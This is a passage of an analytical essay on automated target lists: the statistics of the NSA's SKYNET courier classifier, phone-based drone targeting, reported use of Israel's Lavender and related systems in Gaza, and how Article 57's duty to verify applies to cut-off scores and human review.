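But a tasked selector did not necessarily belong to a courier. The visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". Judging by the figure for chance, about one selector in 800 was already tasked. If that rate held across all 55 million, about 70,000 were tasked, far more than the likely number of couriers. Some of the 21 may also have come from the intelligence reports the analysts used to train the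 forest, and it is unclear whether they excluded these before counting.

The other 479 could have been undiscovered couriers or merchants, and the count of tasked selectors can't distinguish between the two.

### Were these people targets or leads?

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the Ars Technica article's reading of the slides, which is the most alarming one. Drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, and the US government classed most of them as extremists. If the software had chosen them, many may have been innocent.

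The slides don't show that the software chose any of the people killed in drone strikes. They describe an experiment whose results the last slide calls "preliminary", with much still to do. The analysts wrote that the number of tasked selectors near the top of the list was "hopefully indicative" of good performance in the wild, which suggests they didn't yet trust the system. Even the better version would have wrongly flagged more selectors than the number of people drones killed in Pakistan in over a decade, so the government can't have been attacking everyone the software flagged.

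Other documents suggest that the agency treated such lists as leads. The companion slides call for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports, and for analysts to check whom a suspected courier meets at his destination. One of the offices behind SKYNET also worked on the NSA's *Identifier Lead Triage with ECHOBASE* (2012), a presentation from the same month. It says that signals intelligence was very good at producing lists of 50 to more than 10,000 potential leads, and at vetting individual targets by hand. Getting from the lists to individual targets was the problem, because analysts were often left with too many identifiers of "possible interest". The presentation proposes sorting these with automated yes-or-no questions about behaviour, with thresholds that analysts could adjust.

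Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also considers it much more likely that metadata analysis was one source among several than that SKYNET selected targets alone. Zaidan sued the government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim, finding the link between SKYNET and such a list speculative. Zaidan had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike. The ruling concerned what he could plausibly allege about a secret programme, so it doesn't establish that no link existed. There is no public account of what the NSA did with the software after 2012.

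If the names were leads, the share of wrong names left on the list depends on the next check. Suppose analysts review the 4,450 selectors, keep 40 of the 50 couriers and reject 99 per cent of the others. Even this very accurate check leaves 40 couriers and 44 other people, so more than half the list is still wrong. A second check of the same quality would leave 32 couriers and, on average, less than one other person.

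Adding a second check is an old reply to critics of data mining. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) describes 2003 work by Jensen and colleagues in which a second round of classification reduced false alarms while still finding as many of the real targets. But they drew their scores at random from assumed distributions, and in practice both checks may make the same mistakes. An analyst who confirms that Zaidan traveled from Peshawar to Lahore and met militants there has verified the data without learning whether he is a courier. Multiplying the two error rates is justified only if the second check uses information that would distinguish a courier from a reporter.

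The Just Security article also raises the concern that a finding of membership or association might gradually replace a judgment about what someone has done. Even the 50 correct names would need a legal assessment, since a man who carries letters for al-Qaeda doesn't necessarily have a combat function.

### "We kill people based on metadata"

Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and then the CIA until 2009, made this remark in a debate at Johns Hopkins University in April 2014. Many accounts of SKYNET, including The Intercept's, quote it as if it proved how the agency used the software.

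Hayden was distinguishing the metadata used to kill people from the NSA's records of Americans' phone calls. His opponent, the law professor David Cole, had quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content" (Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*). According to ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014), Hayden called that description absolutely correct and added, "We kill people based on metadata, but that's not what we do with this ..." By "this metadata" he meant the phone records, which he said the agency kept in a "lockbox" and could search only under strict limits. The student reporter Jeffery (2014), in *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*, recorded slightly different words but the same contrast.

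So Hayden was defending a domestic programme by distinguishing it from lethal operations abroad. His admission is still striking because he had run both the NSA and the CIA, but he didn't say whether metadata had to be combined with other evidence, and he had left the CIA three years before the SKYNET test. Metadata can also contribute to a killing either by suggesting that an unknown person belongs to an armed group, which was SKYNET's purpose, or by showing where a known person's phone is.

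### Who is holding the phone?

Two months before the debate, The Intercept (2014) had reported on the use of metadata to locate people. Its main source was an anonymous former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the American military's most secret raids and strikes. He said that the NSA located the SIM card or handset of someone already approved as a target, and that the military or the CIA then attacked whoever had it. Leaked NSA documents supported his description of the equipment.

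A drone carries a device that imitates a phone mast and forces the target's phone to connect to it. Schneier explains in *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* that the drone repeatedly measures the phone's signal strength as it flies around, and that each measurement gives an estimate of the distance to the phone. Combining distances from several points gives the phone's position, to within about 30 feet according to The Intercept.

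A strike can kill the wrong person even when the result is accurate. "We're not going after people," the operator said, "we're going after their phones." Some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards associated with them, he said, and others lent their phones to friends, wives or children without knowing that anyone was tracking them. Some Taliban leaders who did know put all their SIM cards in a bag at meetings, mixed them up and handed them out again.

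Swapping SIM cards and lending phones lead to different mistakes. If ten Taliban fighters shuffle their SIM cards, each has a one-in-ten chance of getting his own back, so a strike will probably kill someone other than the man on the list. But the victim may well be another fighter, whom the force could lawfully have attacked had it known who he was. If a target lends his phone to his brother, the strike may kill a civilian. SKYNET's false-alarm rate covers neither mistake, because it measures whether the software picked the right selector, not who was carrying the phone later.

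The operator was "adamant" that the method had killed terrorists and people who helped to plant roadside bombs in Afghanistan. He was equally sure that it had killed innocent people, but he gave no number, so his account can't be used to calculate an error rate. He thought mistakes were more likely in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan, where the United States had fewer informants. The NSA declined to answer questions. Caitlin Hayden, a spokeswoman for the National Security Council, said the government's assessments "are not based on a single piece of information", but would not say whether the government ever ordered strikes without human intelligence.

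The operator agreed that a strike needed at least two sources. Jeremy Scahill, one of the reporters, told Democracy Now! that a phone signal and an aerial image could serve as the two, and that nobody on the ground had to confirm who had the phone. But the two may not be independent evidence of the target's identity. If the crew picks out a man on the video because the signal comes from where he is standing, the video confirms that a man is there but adds little about who he is, unless the crew can recognise him or has followed him from somewhere he is known to live. According to an internal manual quoted in CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc.*, the FBI has told its agents to corroborate phone-tracker results by other means in criminal investigations.

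## What was reported about Israel's target lists in Gaza?

Israeli intelligence officers have said that a scored list of people led directly to strikes in Gaza, which nobody has shown of the NSA's list of suspected couriers. Their account appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) does not name the officers and refers to some of them by a letter.

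The Guardian also reported the story, but its report isn't independent confirmation because it used the same six interviews, as an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website shows. The Israeli military rejects much of what the officers said.

### Lists of people and lists of buildings

The officers described several tools, more than one of which could contribute to the same strike. Lavender scores people. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people who are already on a list and alerts an officer when they seem to have come home. Another tool, Fire Factory, matches approved targets to aircraft and bombs.

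Human Rights Watch used press reports, official statements and leaked or published military material to assess Lavender, the Gospel, "Where's Daddy?" and a tool for monitoring evacuations. It found less information about the Gospel than about Lavender. The Gospel reportedly proposes targets that include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian structures. Intelligence analysts quoted in the press said the army attacks power targets to shock residents into putting pressure on Hamas.

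The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites this figure to argue that software ended a shortage of approved targets. But the total doesn't separate people from buildings, or targets that software proposed from those that analysts found themselves, so it can't be used to estimate how many people the army attacked because of Lavender.

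### From a score to a bombed house

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army used the term "human target" only for senior commanders whom it was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find his address and work out when he was there. The list had a few dozen names, so the staff could do this by hand.

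After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. It then had to find tens of thousands of people, many of whom it didn't know about. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," said B., a senior officer, who explained that Israel hadn't routinely tracked them before the war.

Engineers trained the Lavender software on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which features they shared and looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

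Lavender's actual list of features is secret. The best clue is a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who proposed a very similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. His examples of features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address. These are all proxies, and war makes some of them much less informative. Once bombing has driven most of the population from their homes, a new address is almost no evidence of whether someone is a fighter. One of Abraham's sources made the same point about phones, which people in Gaza were constantly losing, replacing or giving to relatives.

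Human Rights Watch drew further details from a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the algorithm receives some people whom the military has labelled as militants and a much larger number with no label, and learns what distinguishes the two groups.

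Such an algorithm directly learns how closely a person resembles the militants Israel already knew about. To turn this resemblance into a probability that he is a militant, the engineers have to estimate what share of all militants they had already labelled, and usually assume that those militants were typical of the rest. B.'s remark is a reason to doubt that assumption, because if Israel had mostly tracked senior men, Lavender may have learned the habits of commanders and then been used to find foot soldiers.

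Officers chose the cut-off score and sometimes changed it. B. said that his superiors were constantly shouting for more targets, and that on a day without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the system proposed 37,000 people at its peak. Four of the six officers gave this figure. It is the maximum length of a list that kept changing, and none of the officers said that the army attacked everyone on it. Some later accounts present the figure as a minimum. For example, the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* refers to "at least 37,000" recommendations.

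The sources said Lavender was only an auxiliary tool for about two weeks. Intelligence staff then checked a sample of its proposals by hand and were satisfied, and the army let officers adopt the lists wholesale. From then on, officers didn't have to find out why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence about him. For junior militants, they checked only whether the person was a man. The armed groups were thought to have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the system had made a mistake.

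B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and got through dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" and served only to stamp the system's choices. This is one officer's account of his own work, although +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributed the 20-second figure to its intelligence sources in general. The content of the check matters as much as its length, because checking only whether a target is male cannot reveal that he is a civilian, however long the check takes.

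The approved names went into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 targets on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. When a marked man appeared to be at home, an officer could select the house for bombing, subject to a limit on civilian deaths. Two sources put that limit at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the first weeks, though B. said it went up and down and was once as low as five. A US general whom Abraham quotes said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero in the American-led campaign against Islamic State. Sometimes a bomb hit the house when the man was not there, because nobody had confirmed his presence in real time.

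The officers disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. E. said it lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs. Another source said that a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only after two weeks, then by E.'s account there was little time for strikes based on them. The number of people who died because of a score could therefore be much smaller than readers might infer from the figure of 37,000, or it could be in the thousands, as B. implied.

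### Ten per cent of what?

The best-known claim about Lavender, that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, comes from a manual check by intelligence staff. They took a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected as targets and judged that it had correctly identified the person's "affiliation with Hamas" in 90 per cent of cases.

Since the staff sampled only people on the list, the remaining 10 per cent is a wrong-nomination share. It can't be a false-alarm rate, because wrongly flagging 10 per cent of Gaza's civilians would have produced a list of more than 200,000 names. The sample can't be used to estimate the miss rate, since it included nobody the system had passed over.

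If 10 per cent of a list of 37,000 were wrong, the army had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. Suppose that Gaza had 47,653 militants, the number of names in an Israeli intelligence database described in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. The 3,700 mistakes would then be about 0.16 per cent of everyone else in Gaza. SKYNET's first random forest had a similar false-alarm rate, 0.18 per cent, but would have produced a list about 99 per cent wrong or worse. The error rates of the lists differ because the base rates do. On these figures, about one Gazan in 48 would be a militant, whereas couriers in Pakistan were probably thousands of times rarer.

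The estimate of 3,700 is uncertain, though. A sample of 300 could give a result of 10 per cent by chance alone if the true share were anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent, or between 2,600 and 5,100 people on the longest list.

The moving cut-off is a bigger problem. Suppose the staff sampled a list of 20,000 names, of which 10 per cent were wrong. The army then lowers the cut-off and adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 30 per cent are wrong. The longer list contains 7,100 mistakes, or 19 per cent, but officers who remember the test still believe the system is 90 per cent accurate. These numbers are invented, but a test of one list generally does overstate the accuracy of a longer one, because people just below a cut-off resemble known militants less than people above it do.

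No later check seems to have corrected the figure either. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, notes the report that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. Without those assessments, engineers would have had no systematic way to learn which of the dead men had been civilians, and the system could have kept making the same mistakes.

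Some of the officers defended the method. One said that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but that in war there was no time to verify every junior militant, so the army had to accept the errors. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument, since grief and anger distort judgment and a program applies the same rule to everyone. But the officers set the cut-off, and by B.'s own account they lowered it under pressure, so anger could still put civilians at risk even if the scoring was consistent.

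Another source said that mistakes "were treated statistically", so that an officer who was unsure about a particular name could go ahead because the list as a whole was accurate enough. As with the invented town, a list that is accurate on average can still include names that are much more likely to be wrong.

### Who counted as an operative?

The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counted as a correct answer. Abraham describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere writes that the other 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. Affiliation is the broader standard, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers, civil defence workers and civil servants, who could all be described as affiliated with it.

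IDF (2024), a statement by the Israel Defense Forces on their use of data technology, defines a lawful target more narrowly, as a person who belongs to an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", or takes a direct part in hostilities. By that definition, it is an error to nominate a rescue worker who is on the Hamas government's payroll but meets neither condition.

Suppose the reviewers checked 300 people and found 270 affiliated with Hamas. If 60 of those 270 were police officers or rescue workers with no role in the military wing, 90 of the 300 nominations, or 30 per cent, were wrong under the military's own definition. The reported accuracy would still be 90 per cent. On a list of 37,000, the same error rate would mean 11,100 people wrongly nominated. Nobody has published the reviewers' instructions, so the number of police officers and rescue workers counted this way could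 also be close to zero.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. He thought training the system on those workers' data was worse than simply adding them to the list. A rescue worker's calls may look much like those of other civilians, so a system that has learned from them will give higher scores to people with no connection to Hamas.

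B. said that the army at times defined an operative more broadly, and that the system then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but didn't really endanger soldiers. He didn't say how many of them the army attacked.

The sample may also have missed the mistakes that B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". If the reviewers checked only whether the man named in the file was affiliated with Hamas, they would have counted the nomination as correct, even though the bomb would have hit the house of whoever now had the phone.

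### What the Israeli military says

The military issued a statement to the Guardian in April 2024 and a fuller explanation that June, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. In the explanation, the military rejects as "completely false" the claims that these systems use AI to select targets autonomously and that it uses them to strike targets in violation of international law.

| | Abraham's sources | Israeli military |
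|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores nearly every resident for likely membership of an armed group | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence on militants |
| What a name on the list means | In effect an order to attack, if the person is male and expected civilian deaths are within the limit | A piece of information that can never be the sole basis for an attack |
| Who examines it | An officer, for seconds, in the case of junior militants | An analyst independently, then an authorised intelligence officer; a commander decides on the strike |
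| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit for each junior militant in the first weeks | A separate assessment for each strike |

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the military correctly describes what its tools were designed for and how its procedures are meant to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. This may explain some of their disagreement. The military's explanation fits this reading, since much of it sets out what its regulations require. It gives no figures for how long analysts spent on each person or how many proposals they rejected. A regulation that requires independent examination is only weak evidence of what officers did in October 2023.

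The accounts conflict more directly over what Lavender is. The IDF told the Guardian that the supposed system was "simply a database", and that the IDF does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in the 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's head of data science and AI described software that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants and had helped to find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

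The lecture is the strongest evidence that Israel had a scoring tool of this kind, because it came from a named unit before the war and doesn't depend on Abraham's interviews. It is weaker evidence about Lavender itself, since the military could say the lecturer was describing a different program. It also can't show how officers used the scores once the war began.

The military may be right about the name, but RUSI points out that a tool that only finds correlations between intelligence records would still be a decision-support system, and analysts would need to know how reliable those correlations were. A database influences who might be attacked when it brings one man's file to an analyst's attention and not another's.

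### How well does the officers' account hold up?

The Washington Post later reported on the army's AI programme, with more emphasis on the Gospel. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, the software produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, and an analyst vets them before they enter a "target bank". An Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation, according to the version of the article in the NZ Herald. The military said that, if anything, the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

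B. also signed off on his targets, so a required signature is consistent with both accounts. The official didn't say what the officer had to read before signing. On the claim about accuracy, an analyst quoted in the same report thought the army had lowered its standards for acceptable civilian deaths during the war. He said this, combined with faster targeting and doubts about accuracy, produced a higher death toll.

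Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm any other technical details about it. It concluded that Lavender's method was unsuitable for identifying lawful targets and that phone data were not accurate enough to establish who was in a house. But it could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The last point is central to the dispute because the military's defence is that an analyst always consults other information as well.

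Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott's article, objected that nobody can tell whether the unnamed officers are unbiased or how much they personally saw. He also denied that a lawyer has to review every target file. He thought it equally reasonable to conclude from the facts that the army cares about the law and used technology to improve its targeting. Elliott also reports the views of the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that Lavender and the Gospel belong to a "very preliminary" stage, after which more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine the proposals in a target room. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send proposals back.

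Cox is right that anonymity is a weakness, and all six accounts reached the public through one reporter. But hostility to the army probably doesn't explain the accounts, because the officers who defended the system described much the same procedure as those who condemned it. Several also described decisions of their own that could be held against them. The main points therefore seem credible to me as an account of what these officers saw. The exact figures seem much less credible, because some come from one or two people's memories.

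In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released the documentary film *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor write on the film's website, *נז״א*, that 24 soldiers from intelligence and strike roles appear in it and describe harm to civilians on a massive scale as a conscious choice. These soldiers are also anonymous, according to the headline of WWNO's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). The film adds testimony, but it shares a reporter with the 2024 investigation and may share some of its sources.

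Legal scholars mostly have to rely on the same reports. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, acknowledges that these reports are limited and hard to verify. In her shorter article for the Lieber Institute, she argues that if officers checked only a target's sex, this could not "under any circumstances" satisfy the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Woodcock and Rehak, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research paper on Lavender, go further and argue that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law. Wolf uses the reported procedure as an example in a study of verification, without assuming that the army followed it.

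David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions while the army gave outsiders no access to its systems. If things were going wrong, he told The National (2024), it was because people had set the wrong rules, "not because the machines are malfunctioning". The officers' account partly supports him. Lavender may have worked as its engineers intended when it flagged police officers, because someone had set it to look for people like them.

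### What the 2025 database adds

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published figures from a classified database that Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate uses to track militants. That May, the database listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Sources said the names came from the groups' own internal documents, which the reporters could not verify. The list is separate from Lavender's, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Lavender's scores produced it.

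The database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in total. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If that count included all 8,900, at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Leaving out the probable deaths raises the figure to 86 per cent.

The calculation treats everyone who isn't a named dead militant as a civilian, but the intelligence sources said the database omits militants whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. Adding them would lower the civilian share. But the ministry's total probably omits many deaths, and most of those could be civilian.

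The military first gave the reporters a statement that didn't dispute the figures. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to "rephrase" its response and called the figures incorrect, without explaining why. Israeli leaders had publicly claimed that as many as 20,000 militants had been killed. One intelligence source said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," and sources attributed some of the higher claims to an older tally based on commanders' reports from the field.

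A perfect list could have produced the same 83 per cent, so the figure does not measure Lavender's accuracy. If every man on the list were a fighter, and each strike on a house killed him and five relatives who were not, five of every six people killed would be civilians, which is 83 per cent. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the civilian share would rise only to 85 per cent, and if 20 per cent were wrong, to 87 per cent. Doubling the software's error from 10 to 20 per cent changes the result by less than the choice of whether to count the probable deaths.

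The number of people in the house has a much larger effect on the civilian share of deaths. One of the officers Abraham interviewed gave the example of a single militant at home with ten civilians. If a strike kills them all, 91 per cent of the dead are civilians, even though the militant was correctly identified. People made the two decisions that matter most here, which were to attack men at home and to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each of them.

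The total also includes deaths unrelated to any list of people. Some victims were in buildings that the army attacked for other reasons, and ground troops shot others. The proportion of deaths from each cause also changed during the war. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports an estimate by the conflict monitor ACLED for the months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025. By Abraham's account, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes by April 2024, so that practice alone can't explain the high civilian share in 2025.

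The military could estimate how many of the people Lavender had marked in October 2023 belonged to an armed group by checking their names against the membership documents it later acquired, though those documents may be incomplete. This would be more informative than any ratio of deaths. The reporters could not make the comparison because they obtained only totals from the database, without the names.

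## What must be verified when a model proposes the target?

The Israeli military defends its target lists by pointing to the checks that follow a nomination. The law of war requires attackers to check their targets, but states wrote that rule in the 1970s, when people compiled target lists by hand. Lawyers now disagree about how far the rule applies to building the software, and about how much checking a force may skip to move faster.

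### Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I imposes a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must also "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the force must cancel or suspend the attack.

The duty of constant care is wider than the others because it applies to all military operations, as Quéguiner points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006). The ICRC's commentary counts any activity of the armed forces "with a view to combat" as a military operation. That seems to cover compiling a list of people to attack, even months ahead. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the duty to developing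 decision-support systems as well as using them.

An attacker can meet the duty to verify and still be wrong about the target, but he must use the most effective means reasonably available to him. Quéguiner holds that bombing on "mere suspicion" breaks the law. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, commanders must call for more information even if there is "only slight doubt", and must make "a serious check of its accuracy". Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, quotes this passage to show that commanders need to understand how their intelligence was produced.

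An attacker must therefore verify a target as thoroughly as Article 57 requires and also be as sure of it as the doubt rule requires. If analysts do everything feasible and still think it only 60 per cent likely that a man is a fighter, they have met the duty to verify but may have to spare him.

NATO had to apply the duty to cancel on 14 April 1999, after its aircraft had repeatedly attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia. Its planners began to doubt that the vehicles were military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large convoys. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When this revealed civilian vehicles among the military ones, they called off the operation. Quéguiner thinks they were right to stop but might still be liable for not having these doubts before the first attack. The duty also binds the people who carry out a strike, whatever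 their orders, so an officer who hears a child answer the phone he is tracking can't rely on the approved list.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, and its rules on precautions apply to wars between states, so customary law matters a great deal. Wolf considers the duty to verify probably customary in wars against armed groups as well. Quéguiner argues that the Protocol only wrote down an existing duty, although the ICRC's commentary calls it new. The ICRC's list of customary rules, reproduced by Henckaerts in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, also includes the duty to cancel for both kinds of war. Its wording is slightly weaker than the Protocol's because it requires a force to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, while the Protocol simply requires the force to cancel or suspend it.

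### From the definition to the strike

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage of using a decision-support system. Otherwise a force could take great care in deciding whom it may attack and then lawfully be careless in looking for them. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it mistook the embassy for another building, not because anyone thought an embassy was a lawful target.

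| Stage | Possible mistake | A precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the class of lawful targets | The definition includes civilians | Lawyers review the definition |
| Choosing a method of sorting people | The force picks a fast method that makes more mistakes than a slower one | Compare the methods and use the more accurate one |
| Choosing the features | Many civilians share them | Measure the wrong-nomination share before using them |
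| Choosing the cut-off score | It lets in too many civilians | Raise it |
| Checking each name | The operator approves a wrong one | Give the operator new information, time and training |
| Identifying and locating the person | The force finds somebody else | Confirm who is there by a second method |

Wolf sees little sign that armed forces use software to define the class of targets, so defining it remains ordinary legal work. But a scoring system learns the definition only from the examples its engineers label, so the lawyers need to check those labels too.

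Wolf finds no inherent reason why software should nominate more civilians than a human soldier or analyst would. A force can't know whether software or people make fewer mistakes until it has measured the mistakes of both.

### Are proxy features lawful?

Software can sometimes detect the conduct that makes a person a lawful target. For example, a camera system might recognise that someone is carrying ammunition for an armed group, which is the same fact a lawyer would cite. Most systems that score a whole population have to use proxy features instead.

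The law doesn't forbid relying on proxies, and even a uniform is one. Wolf explains that a uniform is a reliable sign when states are able and willing to make their soldiers wear it and to stop everyone else from doing so. Changing phones or joining a WhatsApp group is a less reliable sign because no authority controls who may do either.

Features that are weak evidence individually can be informative together. In Wolf's example, 90 per cent of the people who show all ten features in a set are real targets. Among people who show nine, the share is 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which feature is missing, and among those who show eight it may be 70. Other features lower the probability that a person is a target. If an armed group has almost no women, being female might reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

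On this analysis, proxies are lawful if they are linked closely enough to the facts that make someone a target, but the law sets no numerical threshold. If an extremely high share of the names are wrong and operators fail to correct them, the attacks may be indiscriminate, which the law prohibits outright. A force with a lower share of wrong names still has to consider whether it could feasibly reduce it.

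A set of features can also stop working when the population or its behaviour changes. Wolf imagines software trained on data in which most of the fighters belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. It may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of membership in an armed group, and so flag civilians in a region where everyone belongs to the first ethnic group. The ICRC warns that training data can lose their value quickly once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. A test from before the war may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the list a force is using three months into it, and the force may have to retest or retrain the system.

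### One wrong name in a hundred

The choice of cut-off is the clearest example of a precaution's drawbacks. Wolf supposes that 99 per cent of the people who show every feature in a set are real targets, but that only half of all real targets show every feature. If there are 1,000 real targets, a force that requires every feature will nominate about 505 people. Only about five of them will be nominated wrongly, but the list will omit 500 real targets.

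The force could instead accept anyone who shows 90 per cent of the features. Wolf doesn't put numbers on the result, but suppose the new list contains 800 of the 1,000 real targets and 10 per cent of its names are wrong. It would have about 889 names, 89 of them wrong. The looser rule would have added 300 real targets and 84 civilians, so more than one in five of the added people would not be a target.

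Wolf calls the figure of 1 in 100 the "rate of false positives", but he calculates it from the people the system flags, so it is a wrong-nomination share and changes with the base rate. In a region of the same size with only 100 real targets, a full match would find 50 of them and still flag about five civilians, so 9 per cent of the list would be wrong.

According to Wolf, commanders must weigh the two kinds of error against each other when they set the cut-off. Article 57 therefore governs the decision to lower it because the day's list is too short, even if that looks like a technical adjustment. One Israeli officer said his unit lowered the cut-off for this reason.

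### What can the operator add?

Wolf describes two ways an operator might catch a wrong name. The operator can look at some of the data the software used and ask, "Does this look right?", or apply a fact the software hasn't used. The first check is likely to be weak if the software combined hundreds of features, since nobody could work through the calculation in the time available. A new fact can be a stronger check if it helps distinguish fighters from civilians. The reported check for Lavender was whether the person was male, which could remove only women.

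Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, lists questions that commanders should ask about any intelligence, including how accurate it is, what else could explain it, and what other intelligence could support or disprove it. The answers depend on the source. A photograph may be out of date, and an intercepted call reveals at best what the speaker believes. An officer who has a man's file can put these questions to an analyst, but if he has only a model's score of 87, he doesn't know whether it came mainly from an intercepted call or from a change of address, so he can't know which weaknesses to look for.

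After the operator approves a name, the force still has to find the person. Quéguiner discusses attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003, when US forces located their targets by intercepting satellite phones. The forces reportedly had fairly good evidence that some senior figure was in a building, but no firm knowledge of who it was. Quéguiner doubts that this was enough, because he thinks an attack aimed at a particular individual requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. Matching the caller's voice and asking informants might have met this standard if they had been reliable, but apparently they weren't.

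Face recognition checks the man himself instead of his phone. It produces only a probability, as Andersin explains, so the force must again choose a cut-off. Whatever the method, Quéguiner notes that attackers must update their information if time passes between the decision and the strike.

Even when a force has found the right man at home, it may still not be allowed to bomb the house. Wolf observes that striking people at home seems to maximise the harm to those around them. A separate part of Article 57 requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimise that harm, however certain they are of the target.

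### When is a precaution feasible?

Most of these precautions take time or staff, or cause some targets to be missed, and the law requires only what is feasible. When Britain signed the Protocol, it took "feasible" to mean whatever was practicable in all the circumstances, including those "relevant to the success of military operations". Quéguiner writes that this seemed to let military interests take precedence over humanitarian ones. Britain added humanitarian considerations to its statement when it ratified the Protocol. The treaty on mines and booby traps that the United States joined in 1999 similarly defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military.

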